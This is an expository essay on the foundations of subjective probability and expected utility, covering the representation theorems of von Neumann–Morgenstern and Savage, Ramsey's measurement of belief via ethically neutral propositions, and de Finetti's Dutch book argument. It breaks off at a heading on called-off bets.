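# Ramsey, de Finetti and Jeffrey–Bolker: alternative foundations for subjective probability and expected utility

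## What a representation theorem shows, and how von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage obtain theirs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values are a person's utilities, and the probabilities are her degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can't observe either directly, but we can, at least in principle, observe which options she prefers to which. A representation theorem proves that if her preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which ranking options by expected utility reproduces her preference order.

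Textbooks usually take their representation theorem from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, or from the statistician Leonard Savage. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in Italy in the 1930s, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the United States in the 1960s developed different foundations. Each does without something the standard theorems assume, so it helps to understand the standard theorems first.

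### From an ordering to a scale

A ≼ B means that a person likes option B at least as much as option A. If A ≼ B and B ≼ A both hold, she is indifferent between them. Decision theorists usually assume that the relation is complete (for any two options, at least one of A ≼ B and B ≼ A holds) and transitive (if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C). Both assumptions have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with completeness by describing a person who has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and who may well have no view. Savage (1972) defended transitivity in *The Foundations of Statistics* mostly by introspection. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of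 the three preferences.

Numbers represent a preference ordering when u(A) ≤ u(B) holds exactly if A ≼ B does. For a finite list of options, it is almost trivial that such numbers exist. Complete and transitive preferences rank the options, possibly with ties, so any numbers that rise with the ranking and are equal for tied options will work. These numbers are far from unique, because the preferences fix only their order. Three options ranked without ties can be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 300.

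A ranking of the prizes alone is not enough to compare average utilities. Suppose one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has utilities 0 and 5. A fifty-fifty gamble on the first pair has an average utility of 3, and one on the second pair has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the person's ranking of the prizes the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

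Expected utility therefore needs a scale on which differences can be compared, as they can for temperature. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. On both scales, the step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C. But the figure for 20 °C is twice the figure for 10 °C only in Celsius, since in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. The zero and the unit are free choices. Utility of this kind is unique in the same sense. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. So no option has an absolute utility, and one person's units bear no fixed relation to another's, which means that two people with identical preferences may still differ in how much they care.

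### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: probabilities given, utility derived

Lotteries supply the distances. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Say this happens at 3/4. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and Bangkok gets

u(Bangkok) = ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 1 = ¾.

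If the end points had been 1 and 5, Bangkok's value would have been 4, but this is the same scale after multiplying every value by 4 and adding 1.

The calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as she does. One of these axioms is continuity, the assumption that for any A ≼ B ≼ C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. Some people doubt this when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, although most of them would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

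Independence does the main work. If a person prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery; and the same holds for indifference. To see what this buys, give the traveller a choice between

- an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and
- a 40% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam.

She is indifferent between Bangkok and the ¾ lottery, so by independence she can replace Bangkok with that lottery. The first option then becomes a ½ · ¾ = 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. This step also assumes that she treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall chances. Since a 40% chance of Cardiff is better than a 37.5% chance, she must prefer the second option. The same method works for any lottery. Replacing each prize with an equally good lottery between the best prize and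 the worst reduces the original lottery to a single chance of the best prize, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields only utilities. The probabilities are given in the description of each lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be long-run frequencies. They remarked in a footnote that one could axiomatise probability and preference together, but left that for another occasion. Most decisions require such a joint treatment. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit, for example, may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today.

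### Savage: both derived

Savage started with separate sets of states and consequences. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, five good eggs are in a bowl, a sixth is still in its shell, and someone has to finish the omelet.

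| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The table contains no probabilities, so they have to come from the person's preferences among acts, as do the utilities. The value of an act f is then the sum, over states s, of P(s) · u(f(s)).

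Besides an ordering of the acts, Savage assumed what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican were going to win the election, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat were, so he should buy. The formal axiom is a little different. Suppose two acts have the same consequence whenever it rains. Replace that shared consequence by another, in both acts alike, and the preference between them must stay as it was. This is the counterpart of independence, and it runs into the same trouble, which the French economist Maurice Allais made famous. Savage set out Allais's gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

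| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and also Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The axiom forbids this combination, because the two gambles in each pair have the same last column, and without that column Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage himself at first had these preferences. After drawing up the table he switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error, but some people keep their original preferences after seeing the table.

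Savage's axiom P4 gives "more probable" a meaning. A person has a brown egg and a white egg, and will win a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be good. If she picks the brown egg, then for her it is more probably good. Her choice reflects her beliefs only if the size of the prize doesn't affect it, so she must pick the same egg for a penny. Savage granted that a person might think harder for a dollar, and avoided the difficulty by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

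The axioms so far give only comparisons between events. Savage uses P6, the richness axiom, to derive numerical probabilities from them. P6 requires that if a person prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, to any other consequence, leaves the preference intact. Coin tosses usually provide such a division, since twenty tosses have more than a million possible outcomes. Savage could then divide the states into n events of nearly equal probability, meaning that no r of them together are more probable than any r + 1. For an event B, let k be the largest number of these events whose union is not more probable than B. As n grows, k/n converges to the probability of B.

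Once the probabilities are in hand, acts behave like lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument yields the utilities. The result is a single probability function over events and a utility function unique up to its zero and unit. (For acts with infinitely many possible consequences Savage needed a seventh axiom.)

### What Savage's acts cost

This conclusion is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Savage's proof uses preferences over a very large set of acts. He counts every function from states to consequences as an act, whether or not it corresponds to anything a person could do.

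Another of Savage's axioms, P3, requires a consequence to be equally good in whatever state it occurs. Savage needed this because if a prize were worth more in some states than in others, a person's choice of where to stake it would reveal a mixture of belief and taste. Suppose someone is choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in the heat, so "lemonade" is too coarse to be a consequence and has to be replaced by something more specific, such as "lemonade in hot weather". But the person must rank every function from states to consequences, including one that assigns "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which it is cold. The more detail we add to consequences to keep their value constant, the more of these acts become absurd. Allais's gambles raise the same problem. One can defend the common preferences by saying that winning nothing is worse after turning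 down a guaranteed fortune, but that puts the rejected option into the description of the consequence, which creates more impossible acts. Some philosophers regard these acts as the theory's main defect, while others doubt that it matters much if a person has to rank a few impossibilities.

Savage needed, for every consequence, a constant act that yields it in all states, including an act by which a traveller arrives by plane on a day when the airline has cancelled the flight. In 2018 Gaifman and Liu proved, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, that two constant acts are enough, provided the person is not indifferent between them. They assign the worse one utility 0 and the better one utility 1. The person's preferences among bets with these two prizes fix the probabilities. Suppose a real act produces some other consequence on an event with probability 0.6. To find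 that consequence's utility, we consider an act that yields it on that event and the worse prize otherwise. If the person is indifferent between this act and a bet that pays the better prize with probability 0.3, the consequence has utility 0.3/0.6, or one half. The proof covers only acts with finitely many consequences, each of which some act can actually bring about. Gaifman and Liu argue that real decisions never call for more, which seems right. A consequence must still have the same value in every state where it occurs.

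Their result also doesn't help with the remaining problem, which is that the states must be independent of the acts. Suppose a smoker takes the states to be a long life and a short life. With a long life, smoking is worth 10 to her and quitting 9; with a short life, smoking is worth 2 and quitting 1. Smoking is better by one unit in each state, so Savage's theory ranks it higher whatever the probabilities. But if her chance of a long life is 80% when she quits and 50% when she smokes, quitting is worth 7.4 and smoking only 6. Savage's remedy would be to choose other states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. Suitable states may always exist, but to pick them out one must already know what she believes about the effects of her acts, and the theorem was supposed to extract her beliefs.

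### Measuring beliefs and justifying them

People use representation theorems for measurement and for justification, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, traces much misunderstanding of Ramsey to a failure to distinguish the two. Ramsey held that a degree of belief, like an interval of time, has no precise meaning until one specifies how to measure it. A theorem can show how to measure the degrees of belief of someone who is assumed to already act more or less as expected utility theory describes. Those who use a theorem for justification argue that rationality requires the axioms, that anyone who obeys them has degrees of belief that follow the laws of probability, and that rational degrees of belief are therefore probabilities. Savage cared mainly about norms, and wanted his axioms in order "to police my own decisions for consistency".

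Savage's axiom P6 is harmless as an aid to measurement, where it plays the role of the fine markings on a ruler. But it is an odd requirement of rationality, because nobody is irrational for lacking preferences about a million sequences of coin tosses.

Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that the person weights utilities by them in the usual way. Suppose we square every probability and have the rule for valuing acts take the square root before weighting. All the preferences stay the same, but heads and tails of a fair coin now get ¼ each, which do not add up to 1. The preferences alone cannot settle which set of numbers gives the person's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credit Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, with objections along these lines, and answer that the ordinary expected utility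 reading is the best explanation of the preferences. That is a fair defence of using the theorem to measure degrees of belief, but it does less for justification, because a critic can accept every axiom about preference and still ask why belief should obey the laws of probability.

### The order of events

Ramsey and de Finetti came before the standard theorems. Savage drew his view of probability mainly from de Finetti and his treatment of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern. He found Ramsey's essays close in spirit to his own opening chapters, though he thought the essays had had little influence. Jeffrey's theory is a later rival to Savage's.

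- **1926:** Ramsey writes "Truth and Probability", which reaches print in 1931. He derives utilities and then degrees of belief from preferences among gambles, with the help of an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything else.
- **1930–37:** De Finetti derives probability from betting prices that rule out a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.
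- **1944:** Von Neumann and Morgenstern publish their account of utility; the proof follows in the second edition of 1947.
- **1954:** Savage derives probability and utility together from preferences among acts.
- **1965:** Jeffrey publishes *The Logic of Decision*, in which a person's preferences hold between propositions and acts are simply propositions that she can make true.
- **1966–67:** Bolker publishes the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory.

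## How Ramsey measures desire first and belief second

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) treated probability theory as a logic of partial belief. He thought it useless to advise someone to believe a proposition to degree two-thirds, for example, until we know what believing something to that degree means, so he began with how to measure belief.

The leading view in Cambridge came from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that a logical relation of probability connects any two propositions and that we can at least sometimes perceive it. Someone who is certain of the evidence should then believe the conclusion to the degree that the relation specifies. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these relations and suspected that nobody else could. Everyone agrees that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, although nobody can say exactly what evidence this is relative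 to. But nobody can say what probability connects "this is red" and "that is blue", even though a logical relation should be easiest to see between such simple propositions.

Ramsey rejected the view that a degree of belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He thought it plainly false, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He also thought it would give the wrong scale, because feelings are measured in just noticeable differences, and there is no reason to expect as many of these between ⅓ and ½ as between ⅔ and ⅚. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, considers this too quick, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a sophisticated theory of measurement with thresholds in 1921, which Ramsey did not mention.

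Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He meant how we would act in suitable circumstances, since most beliefs guide no action at any given moment. In the same way, arsenic is poisonous because it would kill someone who ate it, even if nobody does. Ramsey thus measured a belief by its effects, just as physicists had measured electric current by its effect on a magnetic needle when they could only guess what current was. Suppes finds the comparison with current apt but points out that James Clerk Maxwell was not content to treat current as an unknown cause. Suppes also complains that Ramsey hardly discusses how to tell a belief from an idle thought.

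### Money bets and the crossroads

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer a bet and find the lowest odds the person will take. Ramsey regarded this as sound in principle but inexact. An extra pound means less to someone who already has many, so odds in money differ from odds in value. Small stakes reduce this problem, but then people may not bother to think. Some people also enjoy the excitement of a bet, while others dislike it, and the offer itself may change the person's opinion.

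Ramsey therefore looked for a method that covers action in general. He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that psychologists had discarded this assumption, but he thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful even though it is false. To make it precise, he assumed that people weight each good or bad outcome by their degree of belief that it will happen.

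In his example a traveller at a crossroads rather thinks that one road is right, and takes it. Then she sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The surer she is of her road, the less far she will walk to check, so the greatest distance d that she would go is a measure of her confidence. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of the walk. If she asks, she gets r − f(d). If she doesn't, she can expect pr + (1 − p)w, where p is her degree of belief that she is on the right road. At the greatest distance she would go, these are equal, and so

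p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose that this walk means a loss of 15 to her and that the right destination is worth 60 more to her than the wrong one. Then p is 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. She accepts a loss of 15 to remove a one-in-four chance of losing 60. If she had been willing to accept a loss of 30, her degree of belief would have been only 0.5.

### From preferences to a scale of value

The crossroads formula takes numbers for r, w and f(d) as given. Ramsey next dropped this assumption and started from a person's preferences alone. She ranks complete possible courses of the world, which he called α, β, γ and so on, and gambles of the form "α if p, β if not". If we had "the power of the Almighty", and she believed we did, we could offer her any of these options and find out how she ranks them.

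Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries with given chances to measure the distances in utility between outcomes. Ramsey had no given chances, so he had to derive at least one probability from preferences. Suppose a person prefers α to β, but is indifferent between "α if p, β if not" and "β if p, α if not". If she thought p more likely than not, she would prefer the first gamble, and if she thought it less likely, she would prefer the second. So she must believe p to degree ½.

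This reasoning fails if she cares about p itself. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, imagines someone who would have a puppy in one world and a kitten in the other, where p is the proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. A puppy is worth less to her if p is true, so her choice between the two gambles depends on her feelings about disease as well as on the probability of p. Ramsey therefore required p to be ethically neutral. By "good" and "bad" he meant only what a person desires or wants to avoid, so the term has nothing to do with morals. The usual candidate for p is the outcome of a coin toss.

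One such proposition is enough to compare differences in value. Ramsey wrote αβ = γδ to mean that α exceeds β in value by as much as γ exceeds δ. He defined this to hold when the person is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not", where p is neutral and has probability ½. Both outcomes of each gamble then have equal weight, so indifference means that α and δ together are worth as much as β and γ together. For instance, a gamble between worlds worth 12 and 2 is as good as one between worlds worth 10 and 4, because 12 exceeds 10 by as much as 4 exceeds 2.

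To build the scale, we choose two worlds and give the worse one the value 0 and the better one the value 16. We then find a world that the person likes exactly as much as an even gamble between those two. This world is their midpoint, so its value is 8. In the same way, the midpoint of 0 and 8 is 4, the midpoint of 0 and 4 is 2, the midpoint of 8 and 16 is 12, and the midpoint of 8 and 12 is 10. To extend the scale above 16, we find a world such that 16 is the midpoint between it and 0, and give it the value 32.

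With values in hand, Ramsey could measure belief in any proposition p, neutral or not. Find worlds such that the person is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not". Her degree of belief in p is then

(α − γ)/(β − γ).

If α, β and γ have the values 8, 10 and 2, her degree of belief in p is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. The proposition p might be that her party will win the election, which she cares about a great deal. Her caring doesn't distort the measurement, because Ramsey required p to be true in β and false in γ, so the values 10 and 2 already include her feelings about the election.

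### What the axioms do

Ramsey listed eight axioms. They guarantee that the scale of value exists, and he then obtained belief by definition.

| Axioms | What they require | Their job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some ethically neutral proposition has probability ½ for the person. | Provides the starting point |
| 2 | All such propositions agree about which differences are equal. If αβ = γδ, then α is better than β exactly when γ is better than δ. | Makes "equal difference" a coherent notion |
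| 3, 4 | Indifference between options is transitive, and so is equality of differences. | Makes differences in value behave like differences between numbers |
| 5, 6 | Given any three values, exactly one fourth value completes an equal difference. Any two values have exactly one midpoint. | Provides marks wherever the scale needs them |
| 7, 8 | Every progression of values has a limit (continuity), and no value is infinitely far above another (the Archimedean axiom). | Match the values to the real numbers |

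Since any two values have a midpoint, there must be infinitely many worlds. Ramsey gave the Archimedean axiom only by name, and Elliott calls the intended meaning of the continuity axiom something of a mystery. The best guess is that it says every gamble has some world that the person likes equally well.

The construction also uses assumptions outside Ramsey's list of axioms. If swapping the prizes leaves the person indifferent for one pair of worlds, it must do so for every pair, or "probability ½" would depend on the prizes. The ratio that defines her degree of belief in p must also be the same for all suitable worlds. Ramsey accepted that the person has no definite degree of belief wherever such an assumption fails.

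### How the laws of probability follow

To derive the laws of probability, Ramsey introduced bets that are valid only on a condition. The person who is indifferent between 8 for certain and "10 if p, 2 if not" has a degree of belief in p of ¾. She is now offered a further gamble on another proposition, q, in place of the world worth 10. If p is true, she gets a world worth 14 if q is also true and one worth 2 if q is false. If p is false, she gets 2 as before. If she is indifferent to this exchange, Ramsey defined her degree of belief in q given p as (10 − 2)/(14 − 2), or ⅔.

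After the exchange she has a gamble that gives her 14 if p and q are both true and 2 in every other case. It is still worth 8 to her. So her degree of belief in "p and q" is (8 − 2)/(14 − 2), or ½, which is ¾ × ⅔. This is an instance of the product rule, by which the degree of belief in "p and q" equals the degree of belief in p times that in q given p. Ramsey proves the general rule in the same way, by choosing the stakes so that all the losing outcomes have the same value.

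Additivity follows from the definition and the product rule. By the definition, the degrees of belief in q given p and in not-q given p add up to 1, so the degree of belief in not-q given p is ⅓. The product rule then gives "p and not-q" a degree of ¾ × ⅓, or ¼. Since "p and q" has degree ½, the two cases add up to the ¾ for p itself. The same argument applies to any two incompatible propositions A and B, with "A or B" in the role of p and A in the role of q.

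A person's degree of belief in q given p is not the same as the degree to which she would believe q after learning p, because learning p might, for psychological reasons, also change her other beliefs.

Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, like those of formal logic. If someone's beliefs broke these laws, their choices would depend on how the options were described, and a cunning opponent could make a book against them, which is a set of bets on which they would lose money whatever happened. The laws don't determine which consistent set of beliefs to hold. Ramsey wrote that he had nothing useful to say about cases with infinitely many alternatives.

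### Ramsey's sketch and Bradley's reconstruction

Ramsey stated that his axioms match values with real numbers but did not prove it. He thought working out the details would be like calculating "to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley supplies a proof using a theory of measurement that goes back to the mathematician Otto Hölder. The theory assumes that we can rank the steps between pairs of objects by size, and that the ranking is complete and transitive. Reversing two steps must reverse their order, and adding steps must preserve it. We must always be able to mark off a smaller step within a larger one, and enough copies of any step, however small, must exceed any other. Under these conditions, we can assign the objects numbers whose differences reproduce the ranking, and these numbers are unique up to a choice of zero and unit.

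Ramsey's even gambles provide such a ranking of steps. The step from β to α is at least as large as the step from δ to γ when "α if p, δ if not" is at least as good as "β if p, γ if not". Ramsey wrote his axioms in terms of indifference. Bradley restates them in terms of "at least as good as", which lets him apply Hölder's result. Bradley believes that Ramsey knew Hölder's work. Suppes thinks this unlikely, since Ramsey cited only Norman Campbell's simpler treatment, but he too judges the axioms essentially correct.

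To measure belief in p, Ramsey also assumed that for every value there is a world with that value in which p is true, and another in which p is false. This fails when p is true in only one possible world, because that world has only one value. Bradley therefore does without complete worlds and assumes that for any propositions P and Q, there is some R such that "P and R" is as desirable as Q. The idea is that however good or bad something is on average, we can imagine circumstances that would make it as good or as bad as anything else.

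Bradley also grants that few people would accept the axioms as requirements of rationality unless they already believed in expected utility. For instance, the transitivity of equal differences is a complicated condition on gambles when written out. Its only merit seems to be that it makes the scale possible, which is enough for measurement.

### Do ethically neutral propositions exist?

The whole construction depends on the first axiom. Ramsey defined neutrality using Ludwig Wittgenstein's logical atomism, which holds that every proposition is a combination of atomic propositions, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Two worlds can therefore differ only in the truth of one atomic proposition, and that proposition is neutral if the two worlds in every such pair are equally good. A compound proposition is neutral if all its atomic parts are. Few philosophers accept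 logical atomism today, but Ramsey thought that other theories would allow an equivalent definition.

J. H. Sobel argued in 1998 that, even with atomism, hardly any proposition is neutral. He did not care whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head was even, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on it. Elliott replies that this misses Ramsey's definition, which compares worlds that differ only in the hairs, so the winnings are the same in both.

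This answer is not available to someone who rejects atomism. Bradley offers a definition that doesn't need it, on which P is neutral if "P and Q" and "not-P and Q" are each exactly as desirable as Q, for every proposition Q. Elliott shows that this definition is too demanding. Let P be "the coin lands heads", and let Q be "either it lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins". Then "P and Q" means that I receive the money and "not-P and Q" means that I get kicked, so they can't both be exactly as desirable as Q. A similar Q can be constructed for any proposition that could be either true or false. Restricting Q to the outcomes on offer blocks these counterexamples, but we still need a reason to think that everyone has a neutral proposition, and Ramsey gave none.

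Bradley replies that approximately neutral propositions are enough for such an idealised theory. This is a reasonable defence of the measuring procedure, provided the outcomes exclude artificial cases like Elliott's. But if a degree of belief has no precise meaning apart from the way we measure it, as Ramsey held, it is awkward for the procedure to depend on a neutral proposition when some people may not have one.

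Elliott's own theorem avoids the problem by using two equally good worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false, and two equally bad worlds that differ in the same way. One gamble gives the person a good world if p is true and a bad one if it is false, and a second gamble does the reverse. Each gamble uses the version of the world that matches whether p is true. If she is indifferent between the gambles, p has probability ½. It does not matter whether she cares about p, because every world already includes its truth or falsity.

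Elliott's version has to assume that there are enough worlds that, for any two of them, some proposition of probability ½ is true in a world as good as the first and false in a world as good as the second. This assumption is strong, but weaker than what Ramsey assumed about every proposition in order to measure belief. So Elliott's version seems to be an improvement even for someone who accepts ethically neutral coins.

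### Does offering the gambles change the beliefs?

Jeffrey thought that Ramsey's method altered the beliefs it was meant to measure, a fault Ramsey himself had found in money bets. Suppose we offer someone sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To take the offer seriously, she must believe that we can make the weather depend on a coin toss. Believing that would change many of her other beliefs, so we would be measuring beliefs that our offer had created.

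Bradley replies that she need not believe any such thing. We can ask her which gamble she would prefer if both were reliable, and work out her degrees of belief from her answers. She has to consult her own preferences, but she never has to introspect a degree of belief, which is the kind of introspection Ramsey objected to. The method cannot, however, measure belief from behaviour alone. As Bradley says, observing choices works for earthworms as well as for philosophers, but his method requires a subject who can understand a question. The subject must also keep her opinion of p fixed while she imagines the gamble. People can probably do this for a coin toss, but it is less clear that they can when the gamble links the weather to an election.

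The difficulty hardly arises with ordinary prizes. In the 1950s, Suppes and the philosopher Donald Davidson used Ramsey's way of comparing differences in value in theoretical and experimental work at Stanford. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tested a theory that measures utility and subjective probability separately, and the choices of some subjects supported it. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) extended the method to outcomes other than money and used the computed utilities to predict further choices.

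### Are the numbers degrees of belief?

Ramsey's probabilities, like Savage's, are not the only numbers that fit the preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, replaced the probability function p with b = 9p + 1. This gives certainty the value 10 and impossibility the value 1, so b breaks the laws of probability. The person's preferences still fit b if we change how we value gambles. We multiply each outcome's utility by its b, subtract the utility once, and add up the results. For a gamble that yields utility 10 with probability 0.75 and utility 2 otherwise, the values of b are 7.75 and 3.25. The gamble's value is then (77.5 − 10) + (6.5 − 2) = 72, which is nine times the usual 8. Every gamble's value is multiplied by nine, so the ranking stays the same.

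According to Elliott, in the undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, p and b describe the same beliefs in different notation. Similarly, we could record the length of a rod as 10 to the power of its length in metres. Rods of one and two metres would get the numbers 10 and 100, and the two laid end to end would get 1,000, so lengths would multiply where they now add. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics to match, but the rods would be no different. The philosopher Alan Hájek had objected to this sort of answer because b is not a probability function. He is right about b, but this counts against Elliott only if there is a single correct way to assign numbers to beliefs, and we don't require one for lengths.

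Other rival accounts differ in more than notation. Suppose we say that the same person believes p only to degree 0.5, but that outcomes matter 1.5 times as much to her if p is true and half as much if it is false. The gamble's value is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1, which is again 8. This account can reproduce all her preferences among Savage's acts, but it fails for Ramsey's worlds. Suppose she is indifferent between a world in which p is true and one in which it is false, both worth 8 on the original account. The new account values them at 12 and 4, which wrongly implies that she prefers the first.

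Ramsey's numbers depend on his assumption that people weight values by degrees of belief and add them up. He used this assumption even to define value, since the midpoint between two outcomes is whatever the person likes as much as an even gamble on them. Bradley admits that Ramsey did little to defend the assumption. He thinks this weakens Ramsey's claim to have found the logic of partial belief, but not his method of measuring partial belief.

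## How de Finetti derives probability from betting prices

Bruno de Finetti used money bets, which Ramsey had given up because he found them too inexact. In de Finetti's theory, probability is one person's opinion, measured by the price she puts on a bet. He had been publishing the theory since 1930, and *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937) gives his best-known account of it.

De Finetti worked independently of Ramsey. According to *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000), he had written a complete exposition by April 1928, when Ramsey's essay was still unpublished, and he seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. Ramsey was arguing against Keynes, while de Finetti was arguing against mathematicians such as Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the limit of a frequency in an endless series of trials. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti objected that this limit is no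 guide to the trials anyone cares about, since it would stay the same if the first million results were different. If infant mortality kept falling towards zero, its limiting frequency would be zero, but no insurer could rely on that figure today.

### From opinions to prices

Suppose someone values a ticket that pays 100 lire if her team wins at 30 lire. De Finetti took the ratio, 0.30, as her degree of belief that the team will win. He assumed that she would buy or sell at this ratio for any stake, so she would pay 3 lire for a ticket that pays 10 if the team wins, or accept 300 lire for promising to pay 1,000 if it wins.

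The person setting the betting price must not know in advance which side of the bet she will have to take. Gillies compares her to a share dealer, who will quote a low price if he knows the customer wants to sell and a high one if he knows the customer wants to buy. Only a dealer who doesn't know has to quote what he thinks the shares are worth. De Finetti used to have his students price the results of Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best.

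De Finetti compared the laws of probability to formal logic. From the premises that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes, it follows that Socrates is a snake, and it isn't the logician's job to judge the premises. In the same way, any single price between 0 and 1 for an uncertain event is acceptable, but some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose a bettor sets prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 on a team's win, draw and defeat, and each ticket pays 100 lire if its outcome occurs. An opponent can buy all three tickets for 90 lire and is sure to collect 100. If her prices are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, he can sell her the three tickets for 110 lire and pay out only 100.

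### Coherence and the Dutch book theorem

Suppose a person is willing to buy or sell, at price P(E), a bet that pays 1 if E happens and nothing otherwise. If she buys s units of the bet, she gains s(1 − P(E)) if E happens and loses sP(E) if it doesn't. A negative s means that she sells. Her prices are coherent if they allow no Dutch book, which is a finite set of bets at those prices that guarantees her a loss. This means that for every finite list of events, and every choice of s for each event, her total gain is zero or more in at least one possible case.

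The Dutch book theorem says that prices which break the laws of probability are incoherent, meaning that someone who trades at them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Here a person's price for an event is the amount at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If she prices a certain event at 0.9, she will sell a ticket for 0.9 and have to pay out 1. If she gives an event a negative price, she will pay someone to take a ticket that can only bring them money. Additivity works the same way. If A and B are incompatible and she prices A at 0.4, B at 0.3 and "A or B" at 0.6, she will buy tickets on A and on B for a total of 0.7 and sell a ticket on "A or B" for 0.6. The payouts cancel, so she loses 0.1 whatever happens.

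| | A happens | B happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet on A for 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Buy the bet on B for 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Sell the bet on "A or B" for 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| **Total** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |

If she had priced "A or B" at 0.8, the opposite trades would have lost her 0.1. Only a price of 0.7 is safe.

This alone is not a reason to obey the laws of probability, because people who obey them might also be open to a Dutch book. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks the laws will eventually die, which is no reason to obey them because people who obey them will die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, that prices which obey the laws allow no Dutch book. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955.

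To see why, suppose she prices A at 0.4, B at 0.3 and "neither" at 0.3. If we weight her possible gains by these numbers, every bet at her prices has an average gain of zero. Buying the bet on A, for example, gives 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. Any finite set of these bets therefore has an average gain of zero too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain, so no such set exists.

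The theorem holds even if she has prices for only a few events, whereas Ramsey and Savage needed preferences among infinitely many options. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, describe his proof that coherent prices can always be extended to further events. The existing prices usually allow more than one price for a new event. If A costs 0.4, B costs 0.3 and the two events are logically unrelated, "A or B" can have any price from 0.4 to 0.7.

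### Called-off bets

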